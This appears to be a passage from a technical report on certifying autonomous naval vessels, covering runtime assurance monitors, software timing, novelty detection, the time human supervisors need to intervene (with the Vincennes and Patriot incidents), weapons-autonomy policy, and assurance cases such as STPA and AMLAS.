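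Runtime assurance can compensate for a bad decision by the learned planner, but not for late detection. If the vessel detects the other craft at two kilometres, the planner has about 35 seconds to resolve the encounter before the backup takes over. At one kilometre, it has 11 seconds. If glare hides the craft until it is 400 metres away, no switching rule will help.

### Will the software finish in time?

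The half second allowed for deciding is safe only if the software always finishes within it. Engineers start with the worst-case execution time, the longest a program can take on its processor if nothing interrupts it. For conventional control software, an analysis tool calculates an upper limit on how many times each loop can repeat, then adds up the time along the slowest path through the code.

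Several programs usually share a processor, and the more urgent ones interrupt the others. If a program needs up to C seconds of computing, its longest response time R satisfies

R = C + the sum of ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ over all more urgent programs,

where program j runs every Tⱼ seconds for up to Cⱼ seconds, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Suppose the monitor needs 100 milliseconds. The autopilot can interrupt it for 10 milliseconds every 50, and the tracker for 40 milliseconds every 200. Starting with R = 100, the formula gives 160, then 180, then 180 again. The monitor therefore always finishes within 180 milliseconds.

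Engineers also have to add up the delays between programs, because data may wait at each stage. If the camera takes a picture every 250 milliseconds and a boat turns just after one, the turn won't appear until the next. The detector might then take 150 milliseconds, the result might wait up to 200 for the tracker's next run, and the tracker might take 50. This end-to-end latency is 650 milliseconds in the worst case but 425 on average, so a few timed runs could easily miss the longest delay.

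Modern processors make a program's worst-case running time hard to calculate. A cache is a small, fast memory for recently used data. Reading from it takes a few processor cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. Unless analysts can show that the data will be in the cache, they have to assume the slow case, so the calculated limit may be many times longer than any real run. Processor cores that share memory also delay one another. Graphics processors, which run most large neural networks, carry out thousands of calculations at once under scheduling rules that manufacturers often don't publish. These processors may also slow down when they get hot.

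A typical image network performs about the same number of calculations for an empty sea as for a crowded harbour, which makes its timing more predictable. But many detectors then compare overlapping boxes to remove duplicates, and 100 candidate boxes can require up to 4,950 comparisons, while 1,000 can require up to 499,500. Planners that search for a route can also take longer when the encounter is more complicated. The software may therefore be slowest when the vessel has the most craft to avoid.

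When analysis gives no useful limit, engineers can time many runs and fit a statistical curve to the slowest ones. They use the curve to estimate a time that the program will exceed only, say, once in a billion runs. As with sea trials, the result is reliable only if the timed runs represent later use. The shallow-water planner's 20,000 decisions all came from two encounters. Engineers could claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in 6,700 decisions would take longer than 6 milliseconds only if those 20,000 were independent and typical.

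Another solution is an algorithm that always has a usable answer. The planner first finds a simple safe manoeuvre, then improves it until time runs out. Mehmood and colleagues' design works similarly, by following the last plan that passed the check.

Runtime assurance also reduces the amount of software that needs a guaranteed finishing time. If the learned planner is late, the monitor can treat this as a failure and switch to the backup. Engineers then need to guarantee finishing times only for the monitor, the backup, the switch and whatever supplies their data, including any neural network that produces the monitor's tracks. They must also prevent the planner from delaying these parts by tying up a shared processor or memory.

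### Experience in fighter aircraft and rockets

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The primary controller is the pilot. The system predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery maneuver now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

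Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. The system took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

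Its designers ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off.

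To find out when an intervention is a nuisance, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, the designers counted an intervention as nuisance-free if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

This is strong evidence that the method can work with a difficult deadline, but the ground does not move and engineers can map it before take-off. The closest equivalent at sea is a monitor that uses charts to prevent grounding. Avoiding other craft is harder because they move and the vessel has to detect them first.

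Rockets use a more drastic form of runtime assurance. For decades, safety officers on the ground sent a radio command to destroy a rocket that left its permitted path. Many newer rockets carry a system that does this automatically, using satellite and inertial navigation to compare the flight with limits that safety staff loaded before launch. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017. The rules are explicit and contain no learned parts. Destroying the rocket protects people below but always ends the mission, so this is a poor model for a vessel that has to survive.

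SpaceX's first full Starship flight, in April 2023, showed why engineers must time the physical response as well as the software. The onboard system fired its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, according to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. For the example vessel, the physical response is moving the rudder and turning clear, which takes 9.5 of its 11 seconds.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

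Under the IMO's MASS Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD. This is fairly easy for limits on wind or speed, which instruments can measure, but recognising that an image is unlike the training data is much harder.

In a 2018 paper, Liang, Li and Srikant tested a novelty detector called ODIN, set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures from a standard collection of small images. In one test, it wrongly accepted 4.3 percent of pictures from a different collection, compared with 34.7 percent for an earlier method. But at that setting it also rejected one familiar picture in 20. At that rate, a ship's camera that takes four pictures a second would produce 720 false alarms an hour.

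If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about 2 percent of the detector's alarms would be real. In a set of 100,000 pictures, it would flag about 96 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, along with 4,995 familiar ones. Requiring ten alarms in a row would remove many isolated errors, but it would take about 2.5 seconds, during which the fast craft would come 100 metres closer.

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) studies how a vessel could adapt after it leaves its ODD. The program sorts encounters into situations according to the density of two types of vessel and the shortest time to collision. It estimates the probability that each situation leads to another or to a failure, and updates these estimates during operation. If the calculated risk breaks a requirement, the program rules out the most dangerous situations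 one at a time until the risk is acceptable. In the maritime example, the vessel made a crash stop before entering a situation that had been ruled out.

The researchers tested 20 variants of a simplified maritime simulation with randomly changed probabilities. A fixed controller violated the requirements in all 20, while the adapted controller met them in 14. But the requirements were extremely loose, since the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations only had to be below 95 percent. The study shows how to recalculate a guarantee during operation, but the guarantee it tested would have no practical use on a real vessel. The method also assumes that the vessel can avoid the situations it rules out, which may depend on what the other skipper does.

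### Faults that affect the monitor too

A monitor that uses the planner's list of tracks will miss every boat the detector misses. It needs a separate source of information, preferably one that fails for different reasons.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design for cars that combines learned perception with a conventional obstacle detector. The conventional detector uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

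y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.004 and b = 0.2 metres, the guarantee at 450 metres covers only craft at least two metres high. A craft one metre high comes within the guarantee at 200 metres. With the same 11-second response, the closing speed would have to stay below about 18 metres per second. The vessel can thus have a guarantee for low craft, but only if it slows down considerably, and waves or spray might invalidate it.

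Even a monitor with a separate detector may fail for some of the same reasons as the system it checks. Suppose the camera system misses a craft in one encounter in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss it in one encounter in 100,000. If a tenth of the camera system's misses have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as heavy spray or a power failure, both miss it in about one encounter in 9,200.

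Safety standards usually forbid the monitor from using learned outputs, but Bansal and colleagues derive conditions under which it may do so. For example, a car's safety system could use a learned lane detector if neither the lane detector nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other's output. However, both may use the same sensors, so glare could still cause both to fail at once even though they are separate in software.

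The MASS Code covers this problem in general terms. Under the Code, designers should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once and rely mainly on independent layers of protection, with more layers where the risk is higher. A radar-based monitor would be a reasonable layer for a vessel that navigates by camera, but testers should measure how often the two sensors fail together.

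### Where can the vessel go when it is no longer safe?

A backup controller needs somewhere safe to take the vessel. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a car can often stop, while an aeroplane can circle. A ship can stop, but it drifts unless it uses its engines. A current of one metre per second would carry it 3.6 kilometres in an hour. The ship also steers poorly at low speed, may block a shipping lane, and is an easy target in combat.

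Under the MASS Code, a vessel may continue in a degraded state when one function is outside its ODD. If the vessel leaves its OE, it should enter a predefined fallback state, which must not create an intolerable risk. Designers should define how the vessel enters and leaves this state, and the procedure must be testable. The vessel should also notify its crew and remote operators. If it goes beyond its fallback states, its contingency plans apply.

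The Code allows for several fallback states and, depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent state should be available at any time. A single state will rarely suit a whole voyage. In open water, the example vessel might slow down and hold its position. In a shipping lane, it might continue slowly by radar until it can leave. Close to shore with a failed engine, it might have to anchor. Each state needs its own evidence, including how long the vessel takes to reach it. The Code's chapter on fallback states sets no time limit for reaching them.

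Two backups can also conflict, for example if the turn that avoids a fishing boat would put the vessel on a sandbank. Hobbs and colleagues describe separate monitors that deal with the most urgent danger first, and integrated systems that consider all dangers together. Separate monitors are easier to verify, but the vessel may escape one danger by entering another. An integrated system can choose a better manoeuvre, but it costs much more and takes much longer to develop.

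### The cost of switching too often

A cautious monitor can prevent a vessel from finishing its mission. If it switches to the backup by mistake once every ten hours on average, and each switch ends the mission, the vessel has only about a 9 percent chance of completing a 24-hour patrol. With one false switch every 1,000 hours, the chance is about 98 percent. Waiting longer before switching reduces false switches, but it uses up distance that the backup needs.

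Bansal and colleagues propose a compromise in which the safety system asks the learned planner for another plan instead of immediately ordering a full stop. It sends the planner the limits that the first plan broke, and uses the backup only if the new plan also fails the check. This keeps the guarantee as long as the check never approves an unsafe plan and a safe backup remains available. At 41 metres per second, the vehicle travels about 20 metres during each half-second attempt, so the monitor has to start that much earlier.

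In combat, an opponent may deliberately cause the false switches. A barrier filter that always assumes the worst will turn away from any boat that comes close enough, so a few cheap boats could drive an expensive vessel off course. The F-16 system lets pilots turn it off or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. A navy could provide similar settings, but smaller buffers increase the risk of collision, and engineers would need separate evidence for each setting.

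## What can a human supervisor do in the time available?

Designers often expect an operator ashore to notice and step in when software, proofs and backup controllers don't cover a danger, such as when the detector misses a kayak in glare or the planner proposes a turn towards a sandbank. How much the operator can do depends on their role and on how many seconds remain.

### Approving, vetoing and setting limits

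The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) classifies weapons by the operator's role in choosing targets. With a person "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a person "on the loop", it chooses targets itself, but the operator can watch and stop it. With a person "out of the loop", it needs no further intervention once someone has activated it, though people still decide beforehand where, when and against what it may act.

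Designers of the example vessel have the same choice.

| Mode | What the person does | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Authorises each action | The system does not act |
| Veto | Watches, and may stop an action | The system acts |
| Limits set beforehand | Chooses the area, the period and the permitted actions | The system acts within the limits |

When time is short, the last column matters most. If every evasive turn needs approval and the operator is looking at another screen, the vessel holds its course towards the other craft. A veto suits this case better, because the vessel turns even if the operator is not watching, and it can turn back if the manoeuvre was unnecessary. Nobody can recall a shell, so the case for requiring approval is stronger for a gun, although waiting for approval may let a missile through.

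Control centres ashore combine these modes. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes operators who instruct a whole fleet, give one ship shorter-term orders, steer it directly or only monitor it. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* lists four ways an encounter can go under remote supervision. The operator may approve the system's proposed manoeuvre, or reject it and steer by hand. The system may detect the danger but propose nothing, or it may miss the danger and leave the operator to detect it. In that last case no alarm sounds, so the operator may notice the danger too late.

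### Four steps against the clock

Rødseth and colleagues' condition, that the response deadline must exceed the operator's maximum response time, is easier to test if engineers divide the response into steps:

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act < t_left.

Here t_left runs from the alarm to the last moment when an order still works. Testers can measure the total in a simulator. They can also estimate the separate steps, for example by recording when the operator first looks at the alarm and by pausing some runs to ask the operator what is happening.

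In the encounter between the two fast craft, tracking and turning take at least 20 of the 49 seconds, leaving the operator at most 29. An operator who takes 8 seconds to notice the alarm, 10 to understand it, 5 to decide and 2 to give the order would act in time, with four seconds left.

Suppose that one operator supervises two vessels, that both meet a fast craft at the same moment, and that each alarm takes 40 seconds to handle. The operator gives the first order after 40 seconds and the second after 80. The vessels need 20 of the 49 seconds for tracking and turning, which leaves the operator 29. The first order therefore comes 11 seconds too late and the second 51 seconds too late. To save both vessels, the operator would have to handle each alarm in less than 14.5 seconds.

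Overlapping alarms quickly become common as a fleet grows. If each vessel raises alarms at random, averaging one an hour, and each alarm takes 40 seconds to handle, an operator with three vessels will receive an alarm while handling one from another vessel about once every 15 hours. With ten vessels, this happens about once an hour. Real alarms will overlap more often if the vessels operate close together, because the same fog bank or radio failure can affect them all at once.

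### How long takeovers take

Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. To a captain, a ship under a junior officer is somewhat like an autonomous one, because it runs without the captain until something goes wrong. The captains estimated they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call.

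In the most stressful calls they remembered, they took an average of about 3.1 minutes and had an average of 8.1 minutes available. The safety condition, however, depends on the longest response, and the slowest estimates for an emergency reached 10 minutes. The two 15-knot ships have 12 minutes between detection and collision, so a designer who allowed 10 minutes for the response would leave two minutes for everything else.

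The captains also found people more helpful than alarms. In 37 of the most stressful cases, they rated the junior officer's handover effective 27 times and the bridge alarms effective 18 times. An operator who takes over from an autonomous vessel has only the alarms and displays. The captains' figures come from memory and a small sample, so they are better for planning experiments than for setting a time limit. Their times also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already seated at a console avoids.

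*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that operators at a console need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simplified scenarios. That would just fit within the 29 seconds available for one fast craft but would be too slow for two.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested 32 navigators and video gamers in a simulator. Each participant supervised one or three vessels, with or without a decision support system. After monitoring passively for 5 or 30 minutes, they had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. The automation detected the danger and handed over control in the first event, but participants had to detect it themselves in the second.

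Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance, although 30 minutes is much shorter than a normal watch. The study had 32 participants and five factors with two settings each, which make 32 combinations, so it is better evidence about each factor separately than about bad combinations, such as three vessels and 20 seconds. The two events are also hard to compare because they always came in the same order, and participants had practised by the second.

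WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a trial in which a Norwegian control centre supervised the cargo ship Yara Birkeland and two other vessels at once for the first time. The trial shows that this arrangement is practical in normal operation. Testers would also have to stage emergencies on two of the ships at once to learn whether it is safe.

*Foundation models on the bridge* proposes a way to gain time. After an alert, a vision-language model, which can interpret both pictures and text, chooses one cautious manoeuvre or abstains, and gives the operator a short reason. The operator can override the model immediately. During the most urgent seconds, the operator can therefore veto a manoeuvre instead of having to approve it, but this helps only if the manoeuvre is safe and the model chooses it quickly enough.

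### Vincennes and Patriot

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks and displayed them to the crew, and the captain decided whether to fire. Rear Admiral Fogarty led the official inquiry, reported in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his findings with the first public statements. ADST, an American organisation that records diplomatic history, describes the corrected account of the aircraft's identification signal.

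| | First official account | Inquiry's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400–475 mph |
| Height | 7,000–9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside its normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Identification signal | Military | Civilian |

So the ship's sensors had recorded largely correct data, which the crew misread or misreported. The crew were also fighting Iranian gunboats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the airliner took off minutes after that fight began, and one team in the command centre spent the next 3 minutes and 45 seconds dealing with the boats. A nearby American ship, USS Sides, identified the aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

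The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from smaller displays and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing. Time magazine reported that the leaked findings blamed the crew and not the machines, but blame is harder to divide than that, because people under fire can make little use of correct data if they can't understand them quickly.

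The accident shows that a person who approves each shot can make a fatal mistake even with minutes to decide, several times as long as the fast craft allow. An automatic system might also have fired, because the airliner was approaching the ship and did not answer its radio warnings, and a programmer could easily have written rules that treated both as signs of an attack.

The Patriot air-defence system failed differently during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March an American battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The battery also received no reply from the Tornado's identification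 transponder.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little training on false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

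A 2005 US Defense Science Board review described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If all those flights had passed within range and the software had mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have misclassified about four aircraft. An operator who had learned to trust every classification would have fired at those four aircraft as well as the nine missiles.

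In the Tornado case, a person decided to fire but had almost no independent information to check the classification against. Human approval adds little protection under those conditions. Patriot used rules that people had written, so the accidents are not evidence about neural networks in particular. They also don't show that crews should have switched the automation off, since Patriot units faced real missiles and had very little time to respond.

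### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when better evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but sometimes wrong. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events that the aid had not flagged, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

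Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how this tendency varies with knowledge of AI. In a survey, they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser was said to be.

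People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course that gives operators confidence in a system without teaching them how it fails could therefore make them worse supervisors. But these results come from a survey of the public. Naval crews have more training, more information and a stronger reason to be careful, but they also face noise, fatigue and danger, so the size of the effect may be very different.

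### Putting people into the tests

Under the MASS Code, remote operators should take part in validating a system in real-case scenarios before certification. In a simulator, testers can have the automation propose a manoeuvre in each encounter and occasionally make the proposal wrong. The operator should intervene only when necessary. Testers can then measure how often the operator corrects a wrong proposal and how often the operator overrides a good one.

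Both are necessary. Suppose the automation is wrong in one encounter in 100 and the operator corrects 90 percent of these errors, but also overrides one good decision in 100. If every uncorrected error and every mistaken override leads to a failure, the failure rate is

0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0109.

That is 109 failures per 10,000 encounters, compared with 100 if the operator had done nothing, so adding a careful supervisor has made the vessel slightly less safe. As the automation improves, operators must make even fewer mistaken overrides to be useful.

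An operator who catches 90 percent of errors overall might catch only 20 percent of those caused by glare, because the operator sees images from the same dazzled camera. An engineer who relies on the operator to catch the detector's misses should measure how often the operator catches those misses.

Rare errors make such tests slow. To show with 95 percent confidence that operators accept fewer than one wrong proposal in 100, testers need to see them reject about 300 wrong proposals without accepting any. If the automation is wrong once in 1,000 encounters, that takes about 300,000 encounters. Testers can reduce this to about 1,500 by making one proposal in five wrong, but the operators will soon learn to distrust the system and watch it more closely than they would at sea. Importance sampling, which can correct for making dangerous boats more common in a simulation, cannot correct for this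 change in behaviour. Hiding a few errors in long, ordinary training sessions gives slower but more realistic evidence.

Engineers can also include the operator's delay in a proof. If the vessel that needs 500 metres to stop must also wait up to D seconds for an operator, it can hold its speed only when

d > v(T + D) + v²/(2B).

The required distance rises from 510 metres to 710 for a delay of 20 seconds, 1,110 for one minute and 2,310 for three. The proofs about ACAS X similarly assume a maximum reaction time for pilots. Such a limit has to come from experiments with people, and some operator will eventually exceed it. The formula also assumes that the late order is correct, so it would not have covered the Vincennes, whose crew acted in time on a mistaken belief.

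Hazard analysis can address misunderstandings before there is anything to test. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) represents the decisions of the person and the machine as two linked loops, each consisting of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An analyst then asks what could go wrong at every point where information passes between the two. For example, the machine's output might be biased, change greatly after a small change in input, or come with an inaccurate confidence level. The person might also ignore the output or use it in a way the designer did not intend.

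Their worked example is an imaginary system that advises air-traffic controllers on landing order. It is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft with a fuel emergency. The analysis found that the system's advice might keep changing, be impossible for the controller to understand, or take too long to understand. It also found that after several incomprehensible recommendations, a controller might start to ignore them all, or follow one without understanding it.

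On the example vessel, small errors in the other craft's bearing could make the planner alternate between proposing a port turn and a starboard turn, and the operator would have to start again each time. Requiring a clear advantage before the planner changes its proposal would prevent this, but it would also slow the planner's response when the situation really does change. The method helps engineers find such problems early, but Larwood and colleagues did not test it in a trial, and it does not provide a probability for any of the failures.

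Tests of the whole team should therefore measure the outcome, such as how often the vessel and operator together keep 200 metres from other craft, as well as response times and both kinds of error. However, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Beyond Human Error*, no current method links the desired safety properties of a whole system to software requirements that engineers can verify, particularly for teams of people and machines.

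### What the rules ask of the operator

Under Section 8.7 of the IMO's MASS Code, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and assume control. Section 10.7 adds that the software should let them take over within a time that minimises risk and disruption, but neither section specifies a time in seconds.

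Taken literally, the standard rules out some operations. Rødseth and colleagues suggest that an operator who is awake but busy needs one minute. If tracking takes another five seconds and turning takes fifteen, the encounter must last at least 80 seconds. If the vessel detects boats at two kilometres and the other craft approaches at 40 knots, the vessel must slow from 40 knots to less than 9. This assumes it can still turn clear in fifteen seconds at the lower speed. To stay at 40 knots, it must detect the other craft at about 3.3 kilometres. A designer who can do neither should not count on the operator in that encounter, and must show that the automatic systems are safe enough without one.

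The Code is more specific about workload. Regulators who approved a control centre for one vessel may need to review their assumptions when its owner adds a second. A workstation that shows alerts from several vessels should let the operator pass one vessel's alerts to a colleague. In the example with two alarms, this would restore the full 29 seconds for each vessel if the colleague is free and the transfer takes almost no time.

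American policy on weapons is more flexible. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment includes broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon and does not require manual control. The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop or request more input from the operator.

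The clause on human judgment comes from the original 2012 directive. The department updated the directive in January 2023, and that version was still the latest when *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described proposals to change it. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by yearly reviews (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and questioned whether the deadline allowed enough analysis.

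Critics have long found the standard vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 original. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require supervision by operators, ways to intervene or end an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and adequate monitoring data. These features are easier to check than "appropriate" judgment, but none that Liang lists specifies how long the operator must have to act, so a weapon could have a working stop button that nobody can reach in time. British policy has a similar gap. It asks for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

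### Deciding now or deciding earlier

Supporters of keeping a person in each decision argue that somebody must be responsible for a use of force, and that people can recognise situations no designer foresaw. Costello's helicopter tests support the second point, because an automatic landing system failed where a pilot would have used judgement. So does the fact that the crew of USS Sides correctly identified the airliner.

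But the person needs time and independent information to contribute that judgement. A sailor who has ten seconds to accept a classification and nothing to compare it with is unlikely to catch a mistake but could still be blamed for it. When there isn't time for all four steps, approval is mostly a formality, and requiring it may delay a necessary defence.

Commanders can instead make the important decisions during planning, when they have hours and can consult lawyers, engineers and people who know the area. Engineers can then test the resulting limits before anyone relies on them. Suppose a ship's guns may fire automatically only at objects faster than 270 metres per second. They would not have fired automatically at the Iranian airliner, which flew at no more than about 212 metres per second, but they could still fire at the 300-metre-per-second missile in the opening example. However,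 the limit would also prevent automatic fire at slower cruise missiles, and it would not protect a fast friendly jet.

The Patriot accidents are the strongest argument against relying on planning alone. People had chosen the broad classification criteria in advance, without the pressure of an attack, and those criteria suited a different war from the one the crews fought. Someone therefore has to check during the operation whether the plan still fits, and can often take minutes rather than seconds to do it. A commander who sees thousands of friendly flights and very few missiles can order the batteries to stop firing automatically at certain kinds of target, although this leaves them more exposed to a real attack.

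Moving decisions to the planning stage may also make the operator a weaker last safeguard. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, warned that operators who oversee several ships and seldom intervene will lose their skills and "ship sense". Regular simulator practice could help, especially if it includes the rare emergencies in which designers still expect a person to take over.

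In the encounter with the fast craft, the evidence favours letting the vessel turn by itself within limits that people have tested, while allowing an operator who is watching to veto the turn. In the encounter between the two ships, 12 minutes is enough for an alert operator to make a considered decision, and designers have good reason to ask for one. The same vessel may face both situations in one afternoon, so its operator needs to know at all times whether the system is waiting for an answer or is about to act without one.

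## How is the evidence combined, and how much is enough?

Suppose engineers have a proof about the example vessel's planner, a simulation search, an error rate for its detector, a runtime monitor and a test of its operators. Each covers only part of the danger and depends on its own assumptions. Someone still has to judge whether all of this evidence together justifies letting the vessel sail.

Engineers combine the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "the vessel keeps at least 200 metres from other craft in daylight". The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones, explains why they would together make it true, and supports the smallest with evidence such as test reports. The case should also list its assumptions, which it relies on without proving, and its doubts, which are known reasons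 a claim might be false. *E-LENS* (2025) calls gaps in the evidence and faults in the logic "assurance weakeners".

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such a case. Boxes containing claims branch downwards until every branch ends in evidence, and assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them.

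### Where the claims come from

A case can only deal with dangers that somebody has thought of. One way to find them is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could cause them, such as coming too close to another craft.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back.
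3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous.
4. Work out how each dangerous command could come about.

In the third step, analysts consider four possibilities. For the command "turn to starboard", these might lead to the following claims:

| Problem with the command | Example | Claim the case must support |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Glare hides a boat, so the planner orders no turn | The tracker reports boats early enough |
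| It is wrong | The turn leads onto a sandbank | The planner checks the chart before every turn |
| It comes at the wrong time | The planner orders the turn too late | The monitor switches to the backup with 540 metres left |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The operator vetoes the backup's emergency turn halfway through | A veto cannot cancel an emergency turn |

In the last example, the veto and the backup both work as designed, so an analysis of broken parts alone would miss the danger.

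In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, a Warship 2025 conference paper, Barker, Groom and Hussain say STPA is useful for such interactions but often lacks a way to turn its findings into requirements that engineers can verify for AI components. For example, "early enough" needs a number before engineers can verify it. The contracts for the two fast craft specify a detection range of at least 1,455 metres.

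### A small case for the example vessel

The overall claim is that the vessel is acceptably safe on this coast in daylight, when it meets one other craft at a time.

| Claim | Evidence | What falls if the evidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| A. The tracker reports other craft in time and to within 50 metres | 3,000 staged encounters without a failure | A, and every other claim that relies on the same tracks |
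| B. With correct tracks, the vessel keeps 200 metres from a craft that holds its course | Proof about the planner and hull | B, although some simulated runs may still support it |
| C. With correct tracks, it also keeps 200 metres from a craft that turns | A search that finds no failure, then 3,000 random simulated encounters without one | C, so the vessel may sail only where other craft hold their course |
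| D. If the planner crashes or is late, the backup prevents a collision | Proof about the monitor and backup, and a timing analysis | D, so a frozen computer could cause a collision |
| E. In slow encounters, an operator can take over when the vessel asks | Simulator tests with its operators | E, so the vessel must reach a fallback state without help |

Losing claim A does the most damage. Suppose a reviewer notices that all the staged encounters took place around midday. The proofs behind B and D are still valid, but they assume the vessel has a track, and there is no evidence that it will have one when the sun is low. The owner could repeat the encounters at dusk or restrict the vessel to the middle of the day. Claim D might still hold if the monitor has its own radar. The argument templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl include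 one for a safety monitor around a learned component.

As with separate tests of the detector and tracker, the case's limits for A and C also add up to a rough total of two failures in 1,000 encounters, with at least 90 percent confidence.

Whether this is enough depends on what happens after a failure. With ten encounters a day, the vessel could come within 200 metres of another craft once every 50 days, or every 1,200 hours. Its owner will tolerate one serious failure per 100,000 hours, so at most about one in 83 of these close approaches can lead to a serious failure. The backup or the other skipper would have to keep the rest from doing so, and the case doesn't yet have the evidence it needs that they would.

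### AMLAS

Claim A concerns a learned component, and engineers at the University of York have developed a method for this kind of claim. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, has six stages. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that must recognise stop signs:

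1. Scoping: Engineers work out what the whole system needs from the component. The car must detect a stop sign in 95 percent of the pictures it takes within 80 metres of one, and locate it to within 1.2 metres.
2. Requirements: They translate this into measures of performance, and of robustness to conditions such as rain, fog and glare.
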